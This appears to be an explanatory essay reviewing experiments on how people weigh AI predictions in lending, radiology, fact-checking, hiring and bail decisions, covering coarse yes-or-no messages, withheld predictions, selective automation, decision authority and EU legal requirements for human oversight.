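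In an online experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants forecast demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't, which raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, showing participants which facts the algorithm used, but not how it worked, reduced the error by 25%. In a third, steering participants to adjust the algorithm's predictions only for their private information, rather than average them with their own, reduced the error by 34%.

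A list of the AI's inputs lets people check whether the prediction already includes a fact they know. This is different from an explanation of the AI's answer, and explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. But a list may not be enough in practice. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city saw the facts behind each risk score, and most still did worse than the algorithm. Because every judge saw those facts, we can't tell from the study whether they helped.

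### Why a yes-or-no message can beat a probability

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested whether loan specialists make better decisions when they see less detail in an AI's predictions. For some applications, the specialists saw the AI's probability that the applicant would repay. For others, they saw only whether that probability was above a threshold. Having less information can help someone who combines evidence badly, though it can't help a Bayesian.

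Suppose half of all applicants repay, wrongly approving a loan costs as much as wrongly refusing one, and the AI's probability of repayment already reflects everything the specialist knows. The specialist should then approve a loan whenever that probability exceeds 50%. Suppose the specialist puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 30% and the AI puts it at 60%. A specialist who treats the two estimates as independent multiplies odds of 3:7 by 3:2 to get 9:14, or 39%, and wrongly refuses the loan. Now suppose the specialist learns only that the AI's probability is above 50% and that 80% of such applicants repay. Multiplying 3:7 by 4:1 gives 12:7, or 63%, so the specialist correctly approves the loan.

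The message "above 50%" works by grouping a 60% prediction with stronger ones that the specialist would have followed, but it also makes the strongest predictions less persuasive. A specialist who gives an applicant a 15% chance and sees 95% from the AI revises the estimate to 77% and approves. If the same specialist sees only "above 50%", the revised estimate is 41% and the specialist refuses. The message therefore helps overall only if the gains near the threshold outweigh the losses at the extremes.

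Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knew the specialist's own assessment of each applicant, a yes-or-no message with the right threshold would lead to better decisions than the full probability for anyone who departs from Bayes' rule. The proof makes some mild assumptions, such as that a higher AI probability never lowers the specialist's belief. If the specialist gives the AI very little weight, the threshold may have to be higher than the one a Bayesian would use, so that a "yes" is strong enough to change their mind.

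Designers usually don't know the specialist's assessment. In that case, moving the threshold changes both which applicants get a "yes" and which specialists follow it. If a small move hardly affects who follows the message, and those who follow it have views typical of the whole group, the best threshold is close to the point where the AI alone would approve the loan. This result only compares yes-or-no messages with one another, so designers still need to test whether the best one works better than showing the full probability.

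In the experiment, 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience each judged 50 real applications, ten under each of five conditions. They earned 10 cents for each correct decision. The AI was trained on the records of about 300,000 applicants, and the specialists' own assessments added nothing to its predictions.

| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
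| Application and the AI's probability | 70% |
| Application and whether the probability was above 30% | 69% |
| Application and whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Application and whether it was above 70% | 67% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI would have been right 82% of the time. The 50% message closed about a third of the accuracy gap between the AI alone and specialists who saw the probability. Its advantage over the probability was 4 points, with a standard error of 1.7 points, but the advantage shrinks to 2.9 points after adjustment for differences between the applications. The 30% and 70% messages didn't help, probably because each groups some applicants the specialist should approve with some the specialist should refuse.

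Specialists might not choose the message that helps them most. At the end of the study, 69 preferred the full probability, 45 preferred a binary message and 35 preferred no AI. Many chose a threshold above 50% as ideal.

The threshold in a two-way message also reflects a judgment about how bad each error is. The 50% threshold suits someone who considers both errors equally bad, but a doctor who acts at 20% would need a different message and couldn't work out the probability from this one. Coarser messages have a bigger drawback when people have useful evidence of their own, because they then need to know how strong the AI's evidence is. This may be why, as Dreyfuss and Hoong report, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found no benefit from coarser messages among their fact-checkers.

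Another way to offset underweighting is to exaggerate the AI's probability. If someone gives the AI's log-odds half the weight they should, showing them 94% when the AI's estimate is 80% leads them to respond as they should to 80%. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people sometimes decide better with uncalibrated probabilities than with calibrated ones. But an exaggerated probability misleads anyone who takes it at face value, and Dreyfuss and Hoong warn that manipulation erodes trust.

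### Withholding predictions

The radiologists became less accurate when the AI was uncertain, so hiding its uncertain predictions might help. Simulations of this remedy usually assume that people who get no prediction decide as they would without an AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption in their experiment on respiratory failure. One group of clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to do harm.

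When the predictions were withheld, clinicians treated 41% of the cases that didn't need treatment, about the same as the 40% without the AI. But they failed to treat 42% of the cases that did need it, compared with 31% without the AI, so accuracy recovered only partly. In acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

Some clinicians may have assumed that a condition was absent when the AI showed no prediction for it, although all of them had confirmed in writing that a missing prediction did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced users were also older and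 more often physicians.

A missing AI prediction can be evidence about a patient. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, and an AI withholds its prediction whenever its confidence is low. If 30% of the patients without a prediction have the condition, a clinician with no other evidence should raise their estimate for those patients from 15% to 30%. A clinician who takes the missing prediction as a sign that the patient doesn't have the condition will lower the estimate instead.

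The experiment also used an unrealistically good filter. The researchers knew the true diagnoses and withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real system would have to rely on signs of uncertainty, so it would show some confident errors and withhold correct predictions more often.

### Advice for people who will override it

Designers can also keep giving advice but tailor it to the cases where people will follow it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this with 1,083 online participants, who each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants were told which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, a letter from A to E. All the applicants for engineering jobs were good, compared with 60% in sales and 40% in communications.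 Someone who made the best use of either the job or the personality type alone would have been right 76% of the time.

A predictive algorithm recommended hiring every type except A, because at least half the applicants of each other type were good. For type E, this was true only because of the engineers. Participants could already see that they should hire engineers, so the recommendation didn't help with them, and it was wrong for most other type-E applicants. A complementary algorithm therefore recommended against hiring type E. Following it blindly would mean rejecting good engineers, but participants often overrode it in those cases.

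The researchers also tested a version of each algorithm that made no recommendation for types B and C and left those decisions to the participant.

| Algorithm | Correct decisions | Recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Predictive, silent on B and C | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Complementary, silent on B and C | 80.1% | 28.2% |

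People made better decisions with the complementary algorithm even though they overrode it more often, so how often people follow advice is a poor measure of its value. They also beat the 76% that the best algorithm could have reached alone. The silent version of the complementary algorithm would have been best for a perfectly rational participant, but it did no better in practice. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect people found it too complex.

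*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, a related paper, develops a general method for choosing recommendations when people will follow only some of them. Such methods require a good idea of how people will respond. In the hiring experiment, the researchers knew exactly what participants knew, and participants could look up both the applicant pool and the algorithm's rule. An employer would have to learn how people respond from past decisions. If all of those decisions were made without an algorithm, McLaughlin and Spiess propose training the algorithm on the mistakes people made.

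### Feedback and training

The fact-checkers lost more accuracy through overconfidence in their own evidence than through distrust of the AI. An obvious remedy is to show people how often they are right. The fact-checkers remained overconfident even though they saw the correct answer after every statement. This feedback may still have reduced their overconfidence, but everyone received it, so there was no group without feedback to compare them with.

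People need many cases to learn how accurate they are. Someone who gets 7 of 10 practice cases right could have a true accuracy anywhere between about 35% and 93%. Measuring an accuracy of 70% to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 cases, and many more if the person wants to know how often they are right at each level of confidence, such as 60%, 80% or 95%. The loan specialists got feedback on only ten practice applications before they used the AI.

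Training people to reason better has a mixed record. Dreyfuss and Hoong conclude from earlier research that it mostly fails unless it is very extensive, and that any gains don't carry over to other subjects. They cite correlation neglect as a case where training achieves little, but that seems too pessimistic, since a simple reminder roughly halved average neglect in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment.

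In the photograph experiment, telling people how accurate the AI was made no noticeable difference to their answers. Four sessions with an AI also didn't detectably change its effect on radiologists' accuracy. But Jabbour and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and Steyvers as evidence that people can learn from experience how much to trust an AI.

### Recording a judgement first

If people write down a judgement before they see the AI's prediction, the organisation has a record of what they knew and can measure how much that knowledge overlaps with the AI's evidence. But people may then become attached to their first answer.

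In Dreyfuss and Hoong's study, the specialists stated a probability both before and after seeing the second piece of information in 90% of cases, and only afterwards in the other 10%. The researchers separately varied whether the application or the AI's output came first. Neither change systematically affected the specialists' decisions or final probabilities. However, each of the smaller groups had only about 600 AI-assisted decisions, so the study could have missed a difference in accuracy of 3 or 4 percentage points.

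### Showing only what the AI adds

A recorded judgement also makes it possible to correct for overlap. In the earlier example, a radiologist gave a patient a 50% chance of having a condition, the AI gave 30%, and 35% of such patients had it. The display could state that the AI's evidence roughly halves the radiologist's odds, instead of showing 30%. A radiologist who gave this evidence half weight would move from 50% to 42%. If the same radiologist saw only the 30% and treated it as independent, they would move in the wrong direction, to 57%.

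Such a display should be safer because a proof in the radiologist study shows that underweighting the AI does no harm on average if people make no other error. The display would account for the overlap so that people wouldn't have to, but they would still have to give their own evidence full weight.

The calculation needs many past cases with unaided judgements, and it can go wrong when the person knows an unusual fact about the current case. The wording of the display also matters, because a radiologist shown the combined figure of 35% might average it with their own 50% and count their own evidence twice. The third experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues comes closest to testing this remedy, but in that experiment the human added what the algorithm lacked.

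### Experts, online participants and time

None of these experiments tested a remedy on experts over months. The loan specialists and clinicians were professionals, but they judged written cases in online surveys, which took the loan specialists about an hour and the clinicians about 20 minutes. The evidence for showing an algorithm's inputs and for complementary recommendations comes from online participants, and the hiring task took about 12 minutes.

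People's behaviour can change a great deal over time. The radiologists Goldsmith-Pinkham followed were accepting far more of the AI's flagged cases by the second year, without any of these remedies. Advice that suits people in their first hour with an AI may therefore harm them later. For example, the complementary hiring algorithm works only as long as people override it for engineers. If they came to trust it and stopped checking, they would turn away good engineers.

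## Who should make the final decision

People who give an AI's predictions the wrong weight may still know things that the AI doesn't, so it isn't obvious whether they should make the final decision. For each case, an organisation can let the AI decide alone, let a human decide without seeing the AI's prediction, let a human decide after seeing it, or combine the two judgements with a fixed formula. The choice can differ from case to case, because the AI can easily make a prediction for every case, and that prediction can help determine who should decide.

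### The cheapest option for each case

In the radiologist study, Agarwal and colleagues compare the first three options. For each value of the AI's prediction, they choose the option with the lowest total cost:

total cost = m × expected decision loss + cost of human time

Here m is the dollar cost of a miss. The decision loss counts each miss as 1 and each false alarm as a fraction of a miss, based on the priorities implied by the radiologists' choices. A radiologist's time costs $10 per patient, with or without the AI's prediction, and the AI costs nothing.

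Suppose an AI makes the same prediction for 100 patients. The decision loss for the group equals 6 misses if the AI decides, 4 if radiologists decide without seeing the prediction, and 5 if they see it first. The radiologists' time costs $1,000. The table shows the total cost of each option.

| Cost of a miss | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $600 | $1,400 | $1,500 |
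| $500 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,500 |
| $2,000 | $12,000 | $9,000 | $11,000 |

The AI should decide these cases if a miss costs less than $500, and radiologists should decide them alone if it costs more. If radiologists combined the prediction with their other evidence correctly, they would never do worse on average with it than without it, so having them decide alone would never be the best option.

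For airspace opacity, the AI decides almost all cases when a miss costs less than $100. At $100 per miss, paying a radiologist $10 to read a case is worthwhile only if it prevents the equivalent of 10 misses per 100 patients. For comparison, when radiologists read every case alone, the total loss is equivalent to about 12.4 misses per 100 patients.

When a missed diagnosis is serious enough, radiologists take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI decides the other 49% alone, because its decisions on those patients match the diagnostic standard at least as well as decisions involving a radiologist. Compared with having a radiologist read every case alone, the policy with the lowest decision loss improves decisions and saves $4.90 per patient.

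Bayesian radiologists would work with the AI far more often. The share of cases they decide rises steeply once a miss costs more than $100, and they would see the AI's prediction in all of them. But even if a miss cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because in those cases a Bayesian radiologist would make the same decision. For example, someone who considers a miss twice as bad as a false alarm should act when the odds of disease exceed 1:2. If the AI's calibrated prediction is 2%, or odds of 1:49, only evidence that multiplied the odds by more than 24 would change the decision.

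Even where the AI's predictions helped the radiologists, at probabilities below 20%, the AI alone was more accurate than a radiologist with its help. The assistance didn't save the radiologists time either.

The researchers calculated this policy from the experiment's data and did not test it on new cases. They also considered one finding at a time, while a real X-ray report covers many. If an AI could decide each of 14 findings in 90% of patients, independently of the others, it could decide all 14 in only 23% of patients. A radiologist would still have to look at the other 77%, so most of the expected time savings would disappear.

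### When people do worse than the AI they see

Agarwal and colleagues use a simpler rule in their fact-checking study. They compare the accuracy of the AI alone with V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see a calibrated AI probability of x that the statement is true.

If the AI gives a statement a probability x of being true, the AI alone is right with a probability of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Classifying all statements rated 81% as true is therefore right 81% of the time, and classifying all statements rated 24% as false is right 76% of the time. People were right about 79% of the time when they saw 81% and about 73% of the time when they saw 24%, so they would have done better by copying the AI in both cases. When the AI's prediction was 50%, however, they did 12 percentage points better than the AI alone.

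If accuracy is all that matters, the AI should therefore decide wherever V(x) is below the larger of x and 1 − x. For these participants, that meant probabilities below 33% or above 69%. A Bayesian's V(x) would never be below the larger of x and 1 − x, because a Bayesian would disagree with the AI only when their own evidence made a different answer more likely.

V(x) combines the effects of overconfidence, distrust and reduced effort, so an organisation can use it to decide who should handle a case without knowing why people go wrong. But the method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people see. People shown 70% must be equally accurate whether every statement in the group has a probability of 70% or half have 50% and half have 90%.

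### Five policies tested

The researchers estimated V(x) in the first stage of their experiment and used it to predict the accuracy of five policies, which they tested on new participants in the second stage.

| Who decides | What the human sees | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI below 33% and above 69%, human otherwise | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI up to 39% and from 68%, human otherwise | Only that 57% of the remaining statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
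| Human | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Human | One of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Human | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results, but together the misses were larger than chance would easily explain. The largest miss was for people who worked without the AI's assessment. The statements the AI was confident about seem to have been somewhat easier for people too, so people did better without the assessment than V(x) implied.

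Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about, and humans decide the rest, raised accuracy by 2.6 points compared with letting humans decide every case with the AI's help. It was also 1.6 points more accurate than letting the AI decide every case, so the humans contributed something. Showing people the AI's predictions for the cases left to them added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

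The predictions helped much more when humans had to decide every case, raising their accuracy by about 3.5 points. Most of this benefit came from statements on which the AI was confident. If the AI decides those itself, people see only its uncertain predictions, which contain little information.

The first two policies in the table also saved human time. People spent an average of 44.6 seconds per statement when they decided every case with the AI's probability. Averaged over all statements, including those the AI decided, this fell to about 20 seconds under the first policy and 16 under the second, which was almost as accurate as the first. The second policy gives the AI slightly more cases because people who don't see the AI's prediction do worse on cases near the cutoffs.

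Using a formula to combine the AI's assessment with people's answers would have added little accuracy. The classifier described earlier, which did this, was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the first policy. It also needs a human answer for every statement, while selective automation needs one for fewer than half. A formula may help more in radiology, where combining the radiologists' unassisted reports with the AI's predictions ranked patients somewhat better than the AI alone. Neither study tested how people would report their judgements if they knew a formula would use them.

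### Why the studies differ on showing predictions

The fact-checking study recommends showing people the AI's exact probability whenever they decide a case, while the radiologist study usually recommends hiding it. The recommendations probably differ mainly because the radiologists' evidence overlapped heavily with the AI's, while the fact-checkers' evidence overlapped little. Radiologists who ignored the overlap could therefore adjust their judgments in the wrong direction, but fact-checkers who treated the AI's evidence as independent were nearly correct. The fact-checkers also knew that the AI's probabilities were calibrated, and seeing them hardly reduced the quality of their own evidence.

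Showing people less detail would not have helped them, because the estimated V(x) is roughly convex, lowest in the middle and rising toward both ends. Suppose the AI gives half of a group of statements a probability of 24% and the other half 81%. People's average accuracy is about 76% if they see these probabilities, but about 63% if they see only the group's average of about 52%. When V(x) is convex, merging groups in this way can never raise accuracy.

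The best message also depends on whether people know anything useful that the AI doesn't. The researchers repeated the calculation for a designer who only wants people to agree with the AI, which is a sensible goal if the AI already knows everything they do. The best design was then a message with two categories, one for AI assessments above a cutoff near 50% and one for those below it. This fits the result for the loan specialists, who had no useful information beyond the AI's and did best with a yes-or-no message.

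The two studies disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing its predictions on the remaining cases barely helped the fact-checkers and often made the radiologists' decisions worse.

### What happens when the AI improves

V(x) describes people rather than a particular AI, so the researchers could also estimate what would happen with a newer model. They compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements.

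| AI | AI decides everything | Human decides everything with the AI's probability | AI decides confident cases, human the rest | Share decided by humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

When GPT-5.6 Sol has web search, humans judge 13.9% of the statements, but their judgments add almost nothing to its accuracy. Most of these statements have probabilities close to the cutoffs of 33% and 69%, where people and the AI are about equally accurate.

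Giving humans the final say on every decision raises accuracy by nearly a point compared with full automation when the AI is GPT-4o, but lowers it by more than 3 points when the AI is GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. It lowers accuracy with the newer model because people override a much better AI in the same way as they overrode the older one.

These figures are projections, since nobody in the experiment saw GPT-5.6 Sol's assessments. They assume that people who see 60% from GPT-5.6 Sol would be as accurate as people who saw 60% from GPT-4o. That may overestimate people's accuracy. A statement that remains uncertain after GPT-5.6 Sol has searched the web is probably harder than one that GPT-4o was unsure about without searching, and a person's own search is less likely to settle it. But people might learn to trust a better AI more, which would reduce the harm from letting them decide everything.

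Errors in the database's labels make it hard to judge an AI this accurate. The researchers checked 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels. If that share held for all its apparent errors, its real error rate would be about 5%, not 14%. When the AI is right and the label is wrong, a human who agrees with the label appears to have corrected the AI.

### Authority, effort and preferences

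Both studies measure how people behave under particular arrangements and treat accuracy as the goal. But people may put in less effort if they know the AI will decide, and they may not want the same outcome as their employer. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) analyses these problems with a mathematical model.

An organisation must choose one of several projects. The best one for the organisation is worth 1 to it, and another, the employee's favourite, is worth a. The AI identifies the projects' values with probability E, and the employee does so with probability e, which rises with effort. If neither learns the values, they choose a neutral option worth 0.

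If the employee has authority, they choose their favourite when they have identified it and otherwise accept the AI's recommendation. The organisation can expect

e × a + (1 − e) × E

If the AI has authority, it chooses the organisation's best project when it can identify it and otherwise accepts the employee's recommendation. The organisation can then expect

E + (1 − E) × e × a

The second arrangement seems to use the AI better, but it gives the employee less reason to work, because their findings matter only when the AI has no answer. Suppose the AI finds the answer half the time. The employee's favourite project is worth 0.8 to them, the organisation's best project is worth half as much to them, and effort e reduces their payoff by e²/2. The employee then chooses an effort of 0.8 without an AI, 0.6 with an AI if the employee has authority, and 0.4 if the AI has authority. The table gives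 the organisation's expected result.

| Value of the employee's favourite to the organisation | No AI | Employee has authority | AI has authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

If the employee wants nearly the same thing as the organisation, the employee should decide. Giving the AI authority would be worse than having no AI, because the employee would work less and that loss would outweigh what the AI contributes. If their interests differ more, the AI should decide. Athey and colleagues show that the AI should always have authority when E is at least as high as a, no matter how hard the employee would otherwise work.

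A better AI can also make the organisation worse off. In the first row, if the employee had authority and the AI found the answer only 20% of the time, the organisation's result would be 0.70, slightly below the 0.72 it would get without an AI. An organisation might therefore choose a less reliable AI to keep people working. It might even choose one whose recommendations the employee dislikes, so that the employee has a reason to find an alternative. Athey and colleagues call this an antagonistic AI.

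The loss of effort did little harm among the fact-checkers. But in an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022), cited in the fact-checking study, more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40%, and people made more accurate decisions with a less precise AI. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), Athey sees the paper as a response to organisations' need to motivate people differently when AI does part of their job.

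The model leaves out the possibility that people give AI advice the wrong weight. In its main version, the AI either knows the answer or offers none, and the employee never rejects a correct recommendation in favour of a mistaken belief. The model therefore shows why it can be worth giving authority to someone whose effort matters, but not whether that person will use the AI's advice well.

### Does misweighting justify removing the human?

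People can misweight an AI's predictions and still be the better choice to make the final decision. The fact-checkers were overconfident, but they were more accurate than the AI on statements for which its predictions were uncertain. A Bayesian radiologist would weigh everything correctly, but paying for one would be wasteful if their decision always matched the AI's. The choice depends on whether what the human adds outweighs the errors from misweighting and the expense of the human's time.

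This comparison requires measurable outcomes. The number of radiologists the AI outperformed depended on the diagnostic standard, so an organisation could reach a different decision by using a different standard. In bail cases, a court can't observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. The comparison also omits facts that matter to the decision but aren't reflected in the measured outcome, even if the human weighs them well.

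The organisation also has to decide how bad each type of error is. The radiologist study supports almost complete automation if a miss costs less than $100, and human involvement in about half of cases if a miss costs much more. The study does not establish the true cost, which presumably varies by patient and disease. A recommendation to automate the reading of medical images is incomplete unless it states the assumed cost of a miss, because a different cost can reverse the conclusion.

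Automation also depends on the data staying stable. When the AI gives a statement an 81% chance of being true, automation is only about 2 points more accurate than letting a fact-checker decide. If the mix of statements changed so that only 65% of these were true, automation would be right 65% of the time, while people who looked up the statements might catch some of the new errors. Automation is therefore a poor choice where its advantage is small and conditions may change.

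Automation can also hide such a change, because nobody checks the cases the AI decides. An organisation can have humans check a random sample of them, but the sample has to be large. If the AI's error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the organisation would need to check about 480 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a conventional statistical test. At 50 cases a week, this would take almost ten weeks.

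Someone must also answer for the result. A patient or defendant may need a person who can explain a decision, hear an objection and correct a mistake. If the AI decides, responsibility falls on whoever chose the system and set its cutoffs, and the organisation needs to say who that is. Someone must have the power to reopen a case, even if humans don't decide every one.

Some people can beat an algorithm that does better than people on average, as a minority of bail judges did. Removing every judge because most do worse would lose what those few know. Among the fact-checkers, separate policies for stronger and weaker participants would have raised predicted accuracy by no more than about half a point. But they were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, and differences in skill may matter more among experts. To give the better experts more authority, an organisation would first have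 to identify them reliably, which may take many cases.

Even where an AI should make a particular diagnosis, the human's job doesn't necessarily disappear. Agarwal and colleagues point out that radiologists and AI may be substitutes in diagnosing a given case but complement each other across the many tasks of a radiologist's job.

### What the law requires

The law may rule out the policy that looks best on accuracy and cost. The EU's AI Act (2024) sets special rules for high-risk systems, including many used in medicine, hiring, lending and the courts. Once those rules apply, Article 14 will require providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

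Under Article 14, the people in charge must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Article 26 adds that organisations using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

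Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. In other settings, selective automation could therefore comply with Article 14, provided people can monitor the system and step in.

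The EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets a stricter limit. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. So a bank can't necessarily avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

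In practice, the US Food and Drug Administration also favours human involvement. Agarwal and colleagues note in the radiologist study that the AI tools it has approved for clinical decisions typically support clinicians rather than act on their own.

### Does a right to override lead to good overrides?

People who can override an AI can correct its errors, but they can also reject its correct answers. The fact-checkers could reject any of the AI's assessments, and when it was confident, this freedom made them less accurate. To override well, people need evidence that the AI lacks and some ability to tell when that evidence is strong enough to justify overriding it.

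Article 14 mentions the risk of relying too much on an AI but not of relying on it too little. The duty to interpret the output correctly arguably covers both. But if training only warns about automation bias, people who already give the AI too little weight, as the fact-checkers did relative to their own evidence, could rely on it even less.

Giving people the final say may still increase their effort. In the model by Athey and colleagues, people gather more evidence when they have that authority. The benefit depends on people being truly free to decide, and it would probably shrink if managers punished every departure from the AI's recommendation.

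An organisation can check whether overrides help by recording them and comparing them with outcomes. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, overrides of a yes-or-no recommendation improve decisions when more than half of them are right. If a miss is four times as bad, a doctor who orders follow-ups against the AI's advice needs to be right more than one time in five, while a doctor who cancels follow-ups that the AI recommends needs to be right more than four times in five. Cancellations are harder to evaluate, because patients without a follow-up may never learn that they were ill. The hospital would have to follow up at least a random sample of them.
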